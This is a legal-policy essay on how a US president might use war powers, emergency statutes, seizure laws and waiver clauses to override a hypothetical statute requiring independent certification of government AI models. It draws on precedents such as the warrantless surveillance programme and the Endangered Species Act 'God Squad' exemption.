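Congress has declared war 11 times, in five wars, most recently against Romania in June 1942. A declaration automatically activates many standby powers over trade, factories, transport and communications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force*. An authorisation to use force, like the one Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, activates none of them by itself. Fighting that a president starts alone doesn't activate them either, although some statutes apply in "time of war" and a court might find that the fighting qualifies.

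Courts have sometimes interpreted the word "war" strictly. One held that a law extending the time limits for prosecutions when the United States "is at war" did not apply to the Gulf War of 1990–91, which Congress had authorised. In 2008 Congress amended that law to include authorised wars.

| Power or limit | Declared war | Authorised war | President acting alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for withdrawing forces | None | None | 60 days, plus up to 30 to withdraw safely |
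| Seizing a plant under 10 U.S.C. § 4882 | Available | Only in "time of war" or when war is imminent | Only in "time of war" or when war is imminent |
| Closing wire networks under section 706 | After a proclamation | After a proclamation of war or a threat of war | After a proclamation of war or a threat of war |
| Wartime surveillance without a court order | 15 days | None | None |
| Detaining enemy nationals | Available | Only after an actual or threatened invasion or incursion | Only after an actual or threatened invasion or incursion |

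A president rarely needs a declared war to use standby powers. The Congressional Research Service lists more than 250 powers that depend on a war or emergency, and a national emergency declaration is enough for most of them.

The deadline comes from the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over Richard Nixon's veto in 1973. A president who sends forces into hostilities without authorisation must report to Congress within 48 hours, and must withdraw the forces 60 days later unless Congress authorises the operation or extends the deadline. In 2011 Barack Obama continued air operations over Libya well past the deadline. His administration argued that the operations did not amount to "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little danger. The acting head of the OLC disagreed, and Obama overruled her. A president could make the same argument more easily about an AI system attacking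 a foreign network, since no soldier would be at risk.

The war with Iran shows how narrow the War Powers Resolution's 60-day deadline is. The strikes began on 28 February 2026, so the 60 days ended around 1 May, but the limit applied only to the armed forces, not to the domestic powers a president uses because of a war. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reported that in June Trump turned to a Cold War law to replace weapons the conflict had used up. Congress has had to use other legislation to control the Pentagon. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) described lawmakers' frustration over the war, as well as the defense bills they were writing that summer. The Senate's bill restricted officials' travel until they met set objectives. If a president deployed an uncertified model because of a war, the War Powers Resolution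 would not require anyone to switch it off after 60 days.

### Taking over plants and networks

Although the DPA no longer allows seizures, other laws let a president take over a company's facilities. The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* section (10 U.S.C. § 4882) applies "in time of war or when war is imminent", and does not specify who decides that war is imminent. The president may order anything a company makes or could make. If the company refuses the order, or won't fill it at a price the ordering department considers reasonable, the government may take "immediate possession" of a plant that can produce arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces". The government must pay rent, and refusing an order is punishable by up to three years in prison.

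A 1948 law, *Utilization of industry* (50 U.S.C. § 3816), gives the president power over private industry even in peacetime. The president may order articles or materials that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme, and may seize "any plant, mine, or other facility" whose owner doesn't comply. For orders above $25 million, which would include any frontier training run, the president must notify two committees of Congress and wait 60 days to see whether either house objects. A veto by one house is almost certainly invalid since the Supreme Court's decision in *Chadha*, though the duty to give notice and wait may survive.

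Congress wrote both laws for factories. Unlike the DPA, neither mentions services, so they are a rather poor fit for a model that customers use over a network. A copy of the model's weights might count as an article, and a data centre is more obviously a "facility" than a "plant".

Neither law would cancel condition A. The 1948 law expressly keeps in force any state or federal law on the health, safety, security or employment standards of a seized plant's employees. The section contains no words that set any other law aside, though government lawyers might argue that by preserving some laws, Congress implied that others lapse. The condition would apply to the government once it was running the plant. Seizure would help a president mainly by removing a contractor who insisted on waiting for the board's certificate.

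The government can also decide when a seizure ends. During the Second World War, *Executive Order 9473* (Roosevelt, 1944) put plants of the International Nickel Company under government control after interruptions in production. The Secretary of War had to return them within 60 days of deciding that they were working as efficiently as before. A similar order for an AI laboratory could make its return depend on a standard that only the government can judge.

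In wartime the president can also use the Trading with the Enemy Act, which resembles IEEPA but includes a general power to take ownership of foreign property as well as freeze it. A wartime government could use it to take foreign investors' shares in an AI company. That might help create a state AI project, but the new owner would still have to obey the safety statute.

For the evaluators in condition B, communications powers may matter more. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (text on govinfo) lets the president order carriers to give essential messages priority during a war. If he proclaims any national emergency, he may close or take over radio stations. He may do the same with wire communications, which include the cables that carry most internet traffic, only if he proclaims a war or a threat of war. Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the House Committee on Interstate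 and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) recommended adding the wire power. Roosevelt had used the section's existing powers over radio and priority messages within three days of the attack, although JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes section 706 as rarely, if ever, invoked.

Section 706 also lets the president suspend rules, but only those of the Federal Communications Commission, and he can make only changes that the Commission could have made itself. He therefore could not suspend a statute on AI certification. He could, however, close the link that evaluators use to test a model remotely, or that the board uses to monitor training under condition C. The government would say that they could still visit in person. If an evaluator came from an enemy country, the president could detain or deport them under the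 Alien Enemy Act of 1798.

### The argument from command

If none of these statutes permits a deployment, the president's lawyers may argue that he doesn't need Congress's permission. Nearly everyone accepts that Congress could not appoint a rival commander or direct a battle by statute. The dispute is over whether Congress is also barred from controlling other wartime decisions, such as whom to spy on, how to question prisoners and perhaps which AI model to use.

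Supporters argue that war moves faster than legislation and that a force needs one commander. They note that Congress can still refuse to pay for a war it dislikes. Opponents answer that the Constitution gives Congress much more than control of the budget. Congress can declare war, raise armies, make rules for the armed forces and make rules about captures, which in the eighteenth century meant deciding which ships and goods the navy could take.

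Congress used its war powers to limit the undeclared naval war with France. A 1798 law let American warships take armed French vessels but not merchant ships. A 1799 law let them stop American ships sailing to French ports, but the Navy Secretary told captains to stop ships sailing from French ports as well. Following that order, Captain George Little captured the *Flying Fish*, a Danish ship coming from a French port. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), Chief Justice John Marshall held that the order could not make the capture lawful and that Little owed the owners damages. Marshall suggested that the president might have had the power to order such captures if Congress had not legislated.

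*Little* helps the board because Congress had restricted a real military operation during the fighting, and the Supreme Court enforced the restriction. It is weaker against the full constitutional claim that Congress cannot bind the president, since John Adams's government never argued that Congress had no right to make the rule.

The Supreme Court came closer to that question in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006). Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's former driver, faced trial before a military commission that George W. Bush had set up. The Court held, by five votes to three, that the commission broke rules Congress had made for military trials, and that the 2001 force authorisation did not permit Bush to ignore them. In a footnote, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a president may not disregard limits that Congress has imposed "in proper exercise of its own war powers", which leaves a president's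 lawyers room to argue that a particular limit was not a proper exercise of those powers.

Presidents can win such cases. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court let the president disobey a statute on how passports describe a birthplace in Jerusalem, because he alone may recognise foreign governments. But recognition is a narrow diplomatic power, and a requirement to certify a weapon or a computer system looks much more like a rule for the armed forces, which Congress has the power to make.

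### The surveillance programme and the law it ignored

The closest precedent for a secret override of a safety condition is the surveillance programme that Bush started in October 2001. Congress had passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978 to stop presidents from wiretapping people in the United States on their own authority. The act normally required the government to get an order from a special court, and it made surveillance by officials without statutory authority a crime.

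FISA also contained an exclusivity clause, which made the Act and the criminal wiretap law "the exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance. Congress planned for war by letting the president approve surveillance without a court order for 15 days after a declaration of war, which would give Congress time to consider changing the law.

Bush let the National Security Agency (NSA) intercept communications into and out of the country without court orders when it believed that one party was linked to al-Qaeda. The programme also collected phone and internet records in bulk, as the government later acknowledged. Intelligence officials thought FISA's procedures were too slow for the threat, much as Truman's lawyers had thought the DPA's procedures were too slow in 1952.

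The first OLC opinion on the programme itself came on 2 November 2001, after the programme had begun. Its author, John Yoo, was the only OLC lawyer the White House allowed to know about it. His own superior did not know. Yoo's reasoning had several steps:

1. The president has constitutional power to spy on an enemy without a warrant in order to protect the country.
2. If FISA were the only lawful method, it would unconstitutionally restrict that power.
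3. Courts avoid reading a statute in a way that makes it unconstitutional, unless Congress has clearly required that reading.
4. Congress had not clearly done so, which meant that FISA offered a "safe harbor" and the president could also act outside it.

The third step is an ordinary rule of interpretation, but the fourth was very hard to defend. Congress had called FISA's procedures exclusive and had written a specific 15-day exception for war. Yoo did not address that exception, and he left out the steel seizure case. In a passage that the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2016) later declassified, he added a fallback argument that if the surveillance could be a crime under FISA, then FISA was to that extent unconstitutional.

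Secrecy kept other lawyers from checking this work. Bush personally decided which officials outside the operation could learn about it. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the programme as legal on the day he was told of it. The White House briefed a few leaders in Congress, who could not consult freely, and at first told only one judge on the surveillance court, its presiding judge.

Bush renewed the programme about every 45 days, based on a new assessment of the terrorist threat. Staff who wrote these assessments called them the "scary memos". They understood that the programme would probably continue if they described a threat, and lawyers could send a draft back for more information if it did not make a compelling case. A safety statute that let a president renew a waiver on similar evidence might produce the same routine, even if every fact in the assessments was true.

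### The revolt of March 2004

The White House gave more lawyers access to the programme after Yoo left in 2003. Patrick Philbin and the new head of the OLC, Jack Goldsmith, concluded that Yoo had misdescribed parts of it and that some of it had no legal basis. Ashcroft and his deputy attorney general, James Comey, agreed. Ashcroft fell seriously ill on 4 March 2004, a week before the authorisation was due to expire. Comey became acting attorney general and refused to approve a renewal.

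On the evening of 10 March, White House Counsel Alberto Gonzales and Chief of Staff Andrew Card went to Ashcroft's hospital room to have him sign the renewal. Comey was already there. Ashcroft explained his legal objections and told them that Comey was now in charge. Bush renewed the programme anyway the next morning, and Gonzales certified it. The new document stated explicitly that Bush's powers as commander in chief displaced any contrary law, including FISA.

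Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, drafted resignation letters. Mueller told Bush on 12 March that he might leave if Bush ordered the FBI to continue without an opinion from the attorney general. Five days later Bush decided to stop or change the activities that the department considered unlawful.

The revolt shows that officials can make a president back down without a court, but it had serious limits. After Bush signed the renewal, Goldsmith advised Comey that the president's view of the law bound the whole executive branch, and Comey did not order the FBI to stop cooperating. The officials objected only to parts of the programme. Surveillance without court orders continued for almost three more years, and the public did not know about the programme until *The New York Times* revealed it in December 2005.

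The president gave way to people whose resignations would have embarrassed him and whose agencies he needed. An AI project might need fewer such people. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that human limitations restrained earlier expansions of presidential power and that AI removes those limitations. If AI systems already do much of the project's engineering and monitoring, a president may be able to continue the deployment after losing several senior officials.

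### The force authorisation and the 2008 clause

Goldsmith and Philbin replaced Yoo's main theory with one based on the 2001 force authorisation, and the administration defended the programme publicly on that ground. FISA banned surveillance "except as authorized by statute", and in the Department of Justice's *Legal Authorities Supporting the Activities of the National Security Agency* (2006), the OLC argued that the force authorisation was such a statute. It allowed "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible for the attacks. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Supreme Court had held that these words allowed the detention of an American captured in Afghanistan, because detaining enemy fighters is a normal part of war. The OLC argued that intercepting enemy communications is just as normal a part of war.

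In response to FISA's exclusivity clause, the department argued that the Congress of 1978 could not stop later Congresses from authorising surveillance in a different law, or require them to amend FISA first. This is correct, since no Congress can bind its successors, but it doesn't follow that the Congress of 2001 authorised wiretapping when it voted for "force".

FISA's wartime exception was a bigger problem for the Justice Department's argument. If a formal declaration of war allowed the president only 15 days of surveillance without a court order, it would be odd for a force authorisation, which usually activates fewer domestic powers, to allow it indefinitely. The department replied that Congress had left the rules for a longer war for later. Critics could answer that this was why the president had to ask Congress for new rules before the 15 days ended.

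As a last resort, the department argued that if FISA did forbid the programme, the act was unconstitutional "as applied to this narrow context". Congress had expected this argument when it passed FISA in 1978. In their report on the final bill, the negotiators from both houses quoted Jackson's test and said they meant to leave the president only the powers Congress could not take away. They also admitted that the Supreme Court might disagree with them about which powers those were.

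Five months later, *Hamdan* seriously weakened the argument from the force authorisation, but the Supreme Court never ruled on the programme. A federal judge in Michigan held it unlawful in August 2006. An appeals court threw out the case the next year because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their calls. By then the government had begun conducting the wiretapping under orders from the surveillance court.

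The FISA Amendments Act of 2008 tightened FISA's exclusivity clause. Now only an "express statutory authorization" for surveillance can add another lawful method, which closed off the argument that a general vote for military force was enough. The act also legalised much of what Bush had wanted and gave phone companies that had helped him protection from lawsuits. The new clause could not settle whether the Constitution allows Congress to bind the president in this way, because Congress cannot determine the limits of its own power by statute.

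In January 2009, days before Bush left office, the OLC disowned Yoo's claim that FISA had not clearly restricted the president, calling it "not supported by convincing reasoning". The correction came more than seven years after the surveillance programme began. If a secret opinion had approved the deployment of an uncertified model, a correction that slow would have come too late, after several more generations of models.

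### A torture ban and a prisoner exchange

A president can sign a condition into law and, on the same day, reserve the right to disobey it. In 2005 Senator John McCain proposed a ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of detainees. The Senate approved it by 90 votes to 9, well above the two-thirds needed there to override a veto. President George W. Bush signed it on 30 December, but in a signing statement, a president's written comments on a new law, he said his administration would interpret the ban consistently with his authority as commander in chief.

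A signing statement does not change the law, and Bush did not say that he would permit the banned treatment. But he signaled to officials that exceptions might exist, and doing so was easier than a veto fight. If a president signed conditions A to C with a similar reservation, the board would know which argument to expect, but not whether secret orders already relied on it.

Obama went further and acted on such a claim. Congress had required 30 days' notice before the government transferred any prisoner from Guantánamo Bay, and Obama had warned in a signing statement that the restrictions might sometimes be unconstitutional. On 31 May 2014 his administration sent five Taliban prisoners to Qatar in exchange for Bowe Bergdahl, an American soldier whom the Taliban had held for almost five years, and notified the congressional committees the same day.

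The administration argued that a delay could have endangered Bergdahl's life. It doubted that Congress had meant the notice rule to cover such a case, and thought that if Congress had, the rule would unconstitutionally interfere with the president's duty to protect American soldiers. The case was more sympathetic than the surveillance programme because it involved one urgent decision that the government soon made public. Still, the notice period existed so that Congress could object before a transfer, and Congress could not get the prisoners back afterwards.

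In August 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law by using public money for the transfer, but it did not address the constitutional argument. No official went to prison or lost a job over the transfer. A president deciding whether to deploy a model before the board had certified it could reasonably expect few consequences beyond a critical report.

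### If the project becomes a military operation

Suppose the president transfers the state AI project to the Pentagon and declares that all its training and deployment are military operations. A court would look at what the model was doing and what the safety condition prevented, and the declaration would not decide the case. Making steel for weapons did not become part of military command in 1952, and Congress could regulate the capture of ships in 1799 even though that was plainly a military operation.

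The president's claim is weakest against condition C. Training a model is closer to building a weapon than to using one, and Congress has always decided which weapons to fund and on what terms. The project would exist only because Congress had authorised and paid for it. If the board halted a training run, that would not interfere with forces already fighting.

Deployment covers a much wider range of uses, and some of them, such as managing payroll, are not part of military command even if the Pentagon owns the model. If the board withheld a certificate from a model that could stop an attack already under way on American networks, the president could rely on his accepted power to repel sudden attacks. His best argument would follow the narrow form of the 2006 argument, that condition A is valid in general but unconstitutional in this use. A judge might hesitate to reject that argument during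 an attack, but it would weaken each week the model stayed in use without the president asking Congress for an exception.

Against condition B, the president could cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court linked control over access to national security secrets to the role of commander in chief. The Court was describing judges' reluctance to intrude on executive authority over national security "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", and condition B would provide otherwise. Presidents often omit that qualification and quote *Egan* as though their control were absolute. The president's case would be strongest for keeping foreign evaluators away from the plans of a current military operation, and much weaker for denying them all access to the model.

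A new force authorisation could help the president more than the military label. If Congress enacted condition A and later voted for "all necessary and appropriate force" against a rival, government lawyers could argue that the vote covers deploying AI systems because this is now a normal part of war. The Justice Department made a similar argument about surveillance in 2006, and supported it with the long history of armies intercepting enemy messages. Training frontier models has no such history, but using the best available weapon does, and AI-assisted strikes are adding to the history of military AI. The authorisation's wording would matter a great deal, and Congress might settle it quickly, as it did in September 2001, when it took three days to pass one.

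## Safety laws that contain their own emergency exits

In the disputes so far, the president's lawyers had to look for permission outside the safety statute, in a law about factories or foreign trade, or in the Constitution. But Congress often writes a waiver clause into the safety law itself. Such clauses are common in environmental statutes. The Congressional Research Service (2006) listed five statutes, including the Clean Water Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act, that allow exemptions in the "paramount interest of the United States". A sixth, on cleaning up toxic sites, has an exemption specifically for national security.

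Legislators cannot foresee every crisis, and a president is more likely to sign a safety bill that includes an emergency override clause. But an override that meets the clause's terms is lawful, so the strength of the law's protections depends heavily on those terms. Four clauses that Congress wrote between 1954 and 1990 show how much the terms can vary.

### Four waiver clauses

In 1968 a nerve agent test in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep. The next year Congress restricted how the military could move, test and dispose of chemical and biological weapons inside the United States. Under the U.S. Code's *Transportation, open air testing, and disposal*, the Secretary of Defense must first determine that national security requires a test, then give the details to the federal health secretary. The health secretary can have the Surgeon General recommend precautions. If the precautions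 would prevent the test, the president may overrule them but must explain why to Congress.

This resembles condition A, since someone outside the military reviews a dangerous activity before it starts. But the U.S. Code's *Suspension; Presidential authorization* (50 U.S.C. § 1515) lets the president suspend these rules, "or any portion thereof", during a declared war or "any national emergency declared by Congress or by the President". The emergency does not have to involve weapons, and about 50 are in force, so one is already available. The president could, for example, keep the health review and drop the reports to Congress.

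A year later Congress passed a much stricter rule. The U.S. Code's *Disposal; detoxification; report to Congress; emergencies* forbids the disposal of these weapons until someone has made them harmless. The only exception is when immediate disposal is "clearly necessary, in an emergency, to safeguard human life", and Congress must then get an immediate report. Section 1515 doesn't cover this rule, so the president cannot suspend it under that section.

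Section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act, in the U.S. Code's *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency*, applies only when "the Congress declares that a state of war or national emergency exists"; a presidential declaration is not enough. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, may then suspend licences, take back plutonium or enriched uranium, or order a plant to operate, if it judges the step "necessary to the common defense and security". This is only partly a waiver clause, because suspending a licence normally stops a plant from running, and the section does not expressly exempt a plant ordered to operate from safety rules. An order to operate could, however, override an owner's decision to shut a plant down as a precaution.

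Section 112 of the Clean Air Act limits toxic pollutants such as mercury. The section, codified as *Hazardous air pollutants* (42 U.S.C. § 7412(i)(4)), lets the president exempt a plant for up to two years without declaring an emergency, if he determines that "the technology to implement such standard is not available" and that the exemption serves national security. He can extend the exemption any number of times, by up to two years each time, but must report each exemption and extension to Congress.

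The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies to do anything likely to wipe out a protected species. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this rule had no exceptions, and it stopped a dam that was about 90% complete to protect a small fish called the snail darter. Congress responded later that year by creating a committee of senior officials, nicknamed the God Squad, that can grant exemptions. In a panel discussion published as *Gas, the Gulf, and the "God Squad"* (Calhoun, Bratspies and colleagues, 2026), the law professor Pat Parenteau described the ordinary exemption procedure as a last resort. It requires a serious search for alternatives, a hearing much like a trial, and five votes.

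Section 7(j) provides a much shorter route. Once the Secretary of Defense has found an exemption "necessary for reasons of national security", the committee "shall grant" it, whatever the agency plans to do. The government reads "shall" as leaving the committee no choice.

| | Weapons testing, § 1515 | Atomic Energy Act, § 108 | Clean Air Act, § 112(i)(4) | Endangered Species Act, § 7(j) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
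| Who may act | President | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | President | Secretary of Defense, then the committee |
| What they must find | Nothing | Necessary for common defense and security | Technology unavailable, and exemption in the interest of national security | Exemption necessary for national security |
| Who declares the emergency | Congress or the president | Congress | Nobody | Nobody |
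| How long it lasts | As long as the war or emergency | As long as the war or emergency | Two years, renewable without limit | No limit stated |
| Is Congress told? | Through the National Emergencies Act, if the president declared the emergency | Congress must act first | Yes, each time | The clause requires no report |
| Can a court review it? | Very little | Probably | Only in part | Yes, according to both sides, but they dispute which court |

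Courts are more likely to review an exemption granted by a commission or a cabinet secretary than one granted by the president. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges can set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, but the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency. People living near an exempted plant could argue that the president had exceeded his authority under the Clean Air Act, but they would struggle to get a judge to weigh the evidence behind the exemption.

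Congress can make review easier by requiring officials to write down their reasons. The U.S. Code's *National defense waiver*, part of the law on toxic substances, requires a written record of the basis for each waiver. A judge can examine that record in private, which would make secrecy a weaker excuse for avoiding review.

### The Navy's sonar exercises

In 2007 the Navy was planning 14 large exercises off southern California to practise finding quiet submarines with mid-frequency sonar, which can injure whales and other marine mammals. On 23 January the Pentagon exempted this sonar from the Marine Mammal Protection Act for two years, as the U.S. Navy's *New National Defense Exemption to MMPA Authorized for Navy* (2007) announced. The exemption covered major exercises and established training areas. The Navy said it needed the time to work with the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration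 (NOAA), which protects whales. When the exemption expired in January 2009, NOAA gave the Navy ordinary authorisations for its main training areas.

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued under other laws. A federal judge ordered precautions, including switching off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. In January 2008 President George W. Bush exempted the exercises from the coastal protection law. Bush (2008) determined that they were in "the paramount interest of the United States" and that complying would undermine realistic training. A president can use that law's waiver only after a court has ruled against the agency and the Secretary of Commerce has certified that mediation is unlikely to work. White House officials also declared that an emergency excused the Navy from the usual environmental study, but the judge rejected this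 and kept her order.

In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions that the Navy had challenged, without deciding whether either waiver was valid. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. He added that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the harm to whales in any case.

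A certification board that asked a court to stop a deployment quickly would probably have to meet the same legal standard. It would have to show that a model it had not finished testing was likely to cause serious harm, and the tests the government had skipped might have provided the best evidence of that harm.

### Clean Air Act exemptions by email

On 12 March 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to explain why their plants should not have to meet nine recent rules on toxic air pollution. The rules covered coal power, steel, tyres, chemicals and other industries. EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information* gave companies until 31 March to email a request, and said that a request did not guarantee an exemption.

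On 17 July President Trump signed four proclamations granting two-year exemptions to plants in several industries (Sowecke and Self, 2025, *Trump Air Emissions Carveouts Cloud The Regulatory Picture*). No earlier president appears to have used the clause, which Congress wrote in 1990.

The finding about technology should be the harder one to make. Section 112 requires the EPA to base its minimum standards on what the cleanest plants already achieve, so the technology is usually already in use somewhere. An old plant may be unable to install it before the deadline, but that is harder to believe of a long list of plants with different owners. The proclamations dealt with this by stating that the technology was not commercially viable in time, which is much easier to show than that it did not exist.

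The two-year limit also protects less than it seems to, because the EPA was reconsidering the same nine rules. If it weakened them before the exemptions ran out, the plants might never have to meet the original standards. An agency could weaken testing standards for AI models in the same way if Congress had left it to set those standards by regulation.

In April 2026 Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Adam Schiff introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would require congressional approval for certain Clean Air Act exemptions and would abolish one of them. The president could veto the bill.

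### An exemption for Gulf oil and gas

According to Earthjustice, a legal group suing over the Endangered Species Committee's latest decision, the committee had exempted only two projects before 2026, and a court later overturned one of those exemptions, for logging in northern spotted owl habitat. Nobody had used section 7(j) before then.

On 13 March 2026, about two weeks into the war with Iran, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth found that national security required an exemption for all oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, asked a federal judge to postpone the committee's meeting, but Newsday reported that he refused. On 31 March the committee met for 16 minutes, compared with four weeks for the spotted owl hearing, heard no outside experts and approved the exemption unanimously. The new exemption covered a whole industry,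 had no conditions and could affect at least 20 protected species.

Hegseth argued that the armed forces need secure energy supplies and that disputes over species divert resources from their main work. His finding also asserted that "litigation threatens national security", as quoted in Earthjustice's complaint. The litigation risk was real, since in August 2024 a Maryland judge had struck down the government's previous study of how drilling in the Gulf affects protected species (Noe, Petersen and colleagues, 2026, *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge to Key ESA Decision for Oil and Gas*). But the judge delayed the ruling's effect so that the government could write a new study, which it finished in May 2025.

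The exemption does not seem "necessary" in the ordinary sense. Officials had not refused any Gulf drilling permits because of the Act, according to Earthjustice's *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections*, and Gulf production was rising. The new study found that drilling threatened the survival of one species, the Rice's whale, of which about 50 remain, but that ships could avoid the danger by watching for whales and slowing down.

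Mark Nevitt, a law professor at Emory University, contrasted the finding with the sonar case, in which naval officers gave sworn evidence about how particular restrictions would affect training. Legal Planet's *Judicial Review of the Hegseth Gambit* (2026) raised the concern that reasons this indirect would make almost anything affecting the economy a matter of national security. Nevitt also cited *Cole v. Young* (1956), in which the Supreme Court interpreted "national security" more narrowly in a law on dismissing federal employees. The government has the simpler textual argument, because Congress left the finding to the Secretary of Defense and did not define "national security."

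The exemption affected other lawsuits before any court had ruled on its legality. In April a Louisiana judge dropped his order for another study of the Rice's whale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Drops Order to Redo Whale Study After ‘God Squad’ Action* (2026). In June the Maryland court dismissed a challenge to the 2025 study because the exemption had made the case pointless. A waiver might likewise end a board's pending lawsuit over an uncertified model.

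Much of the early litigation over the exemption was about which courts could hear it. In an amended complaint in April, NRDC (2026) argued that a district court could hear its case because the rule sending challenges to the federal appeals courts covers only the ordinary procedure, which the committee had skipped. The Department of Justice (2026) argued in June that only the appeals courts could hear challenges. Defenders of Wildlife filed the fifth lawsuit directly in an appeals court (Stevenson, 2026, *Another green group steps into 'God Squad' fight*). In November a court ended a fourth lawsuit over Gulf drilling, according to *Court kills fourth lawsuit challenging Gulf oil drilling* (WORLD, 2026). No court appears to have set the exemption aside.

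Oil companies must still obey the Marine Mammal Protection Act, because the exemption covers only the Endangered Species Act. Noe and colleagues, who advise the industry, warn that a company that stops protecting whales could face enforcement under the marine mammal law. Trump has told the committee to meet every quarter, according to NRDC, so more exemptions may follow.

### Why some waiver clauses go unused

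Presidents have not consistently used the looser of these four clauses more often than the stricter ones. Section 108, which requires a declaration by Congress, has apparently never been used. Congress last declared war in 1942, twelve years before it passed the Atomic Energy Act. But section 1515, which requires only a national emergency of any kind, has no known use either.

Presidents after Richard Nixon had little reason to suspend the testing rules, because he renounced biological weapons six days after section 1515 became law and the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons in 2023. The Atomic Energy Act exempts the military's own reactors from civilian licensing, so the government has less need for a waiver in wartime.

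The clauses in the Clean Air Act and Endangered Species Act are better evidence, because those acts restrict things that governments and companies want to do all the time. Both clauses let the executive make the security finding without declaring an emergency or holding a hearing, and exempt many sites at once. Yet they had apparently gone unused for 35 and 48 years respectively. Their wording had not changed in 2025 and 2026, but the president was much more willing to use them.

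The best comparison is within the Endangered Species Act, which lets the same committee grant exemptions through either a procedure with a hearing or a security procedure. In 48 years, the committee granted two exemptions after hearings, each for a specific project, and only one survived in court. Under the security procedure, it exempted an entire industry 18 days after Hegseth's finding. This suggests that hearings and evidence restrain officials, but the security procedure has been used only once, by an administration that might have used the slower procedure aggressively too.

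There are too few cases to conclude that a clause is safe because nobody has used it. The sonar dispute gives some reason to prefer exemptions that name an activity and expire, since the Navy returned to ordinary authorisations. But the Navy wanted those authorisations, and an agency was willing to issue them. An AI project that saw its certification board as an obstacle might ask for another two-year exemption instead.

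### Condition A with the loosest and tightest clauses

A version of condition A modelled on section 1515 might read:

> The project may not deploy any model until the board certifies it. The president may suspend all or part of this rule while any national emergency is in force.

A version modelled on section 108 would be much stricter:

> The project shall not deploy any model until the board certifies it. If Congress declares a war or national emergency, the board may allow deployment without a certificate when it judges this necessary for the common defense.

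Suppose intelligence agencies report that a rival state will deploy a more capable model within a month. Under the looser version, the president could sign an order the same day citing the 1979 emergency over Iran. The order would have to name the power he was using, but he would not have to show any connection between Iran and the model, or find that the deployment was safe or even useful.

The order would also suspend the rule itself, so every later model would be exempt until the emergency ended. The surveillance law's wartime exception ended after 15 days, but presidents have renewed the Iran emergency for 47 years.

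Under the stricter version, the president would first need a declaration from Congress. This could come quickly, since Congress declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor. He would then have to persuade the board, which might allow a narrow defensive use and refuse everything else. This protection depends on the board's independence, because a president who could dismiss its members might get the answer he wanted. The clause would also be useless in an attack that gave the government only hours to respond, and the president would then probably rely on his powers as commander in chief.

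A clause modelled on the Clean Air Act would suit AI badly, though it looks like a reasonable compromise. To invoke it, the president would have to find that the tests needed to certify the model were not available. Methods for testing frontier models are still immature, so that finding would often be true, particularly for the newest and least understood models.

Section 7(j) would give the board even less say. If the statute provided that the board "shall" certify any model the Secretary of War found necessary for national security, the project would always have a certificate, but the certificate would show only that the Secretary wanted to deploy the model.

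## Who could enforce the conditions against the president

A president with no waiver clause to use may decide he doesn't need a legal argument. He can order the project to deploy an uncertified model while condition A is still legally in force. The condition then matters only if a judge, an official or Congress can make him obey it.

### Finding someone who can sue

Even when the government is breaking the law, federal courts will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged the 2008 law that had legalised much of George W. Bush's surveillance programme. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that they lacked standing, because they could not show that the government was about to intercept their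 own calls. A citizen worried about an untested model would have an even weaker claim to standing, because everyone shares that danger and judges normally leave such general complaints to elected politicians.

| Possible plaintiff | Injury | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluator | Loses the access that condition B guarantees | Winning restores access but doesn't stop the deployment |
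| Certification board | Loses its role under the statute | The Justice Department normally represents agencies, and it would be defending the president |
| Company running the project | Has to break a safety law | May want to deploy |
| Project employee | Loses a job for refusing to help | The case is about the job |
| Person the model harms | Loses a benefit, for example | Has to find out that the agency used the model |
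| Member of Congress | Sees the executive ignore a law | *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) rules out most such suits |

The clearest challenge under condition A might come from someone who was denied benefits by an uncertified model. If the military deploys a model in secret, there may never be a comparable plaintiff. Congress could let the board hire its own lawyers, but judges sometimes doubt that two parts of the executive branch can be genuine opponents in court.

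### Secret evidence and narrow remedies

Even a plaintiff with standing may be unable to use the evidence. Under the state secrets privilege, the head of a department can ask a judge to exclude information whose disclosure would endanger national security. In the leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force crash asked for the accident report, and the Air Force replied that the flight had been testing secret equipment. The Supreme Court let it withhold the report without any judge reading it. Relatives who obtained the declassified report decades later said it described poor maintenance and contained no real secrets.

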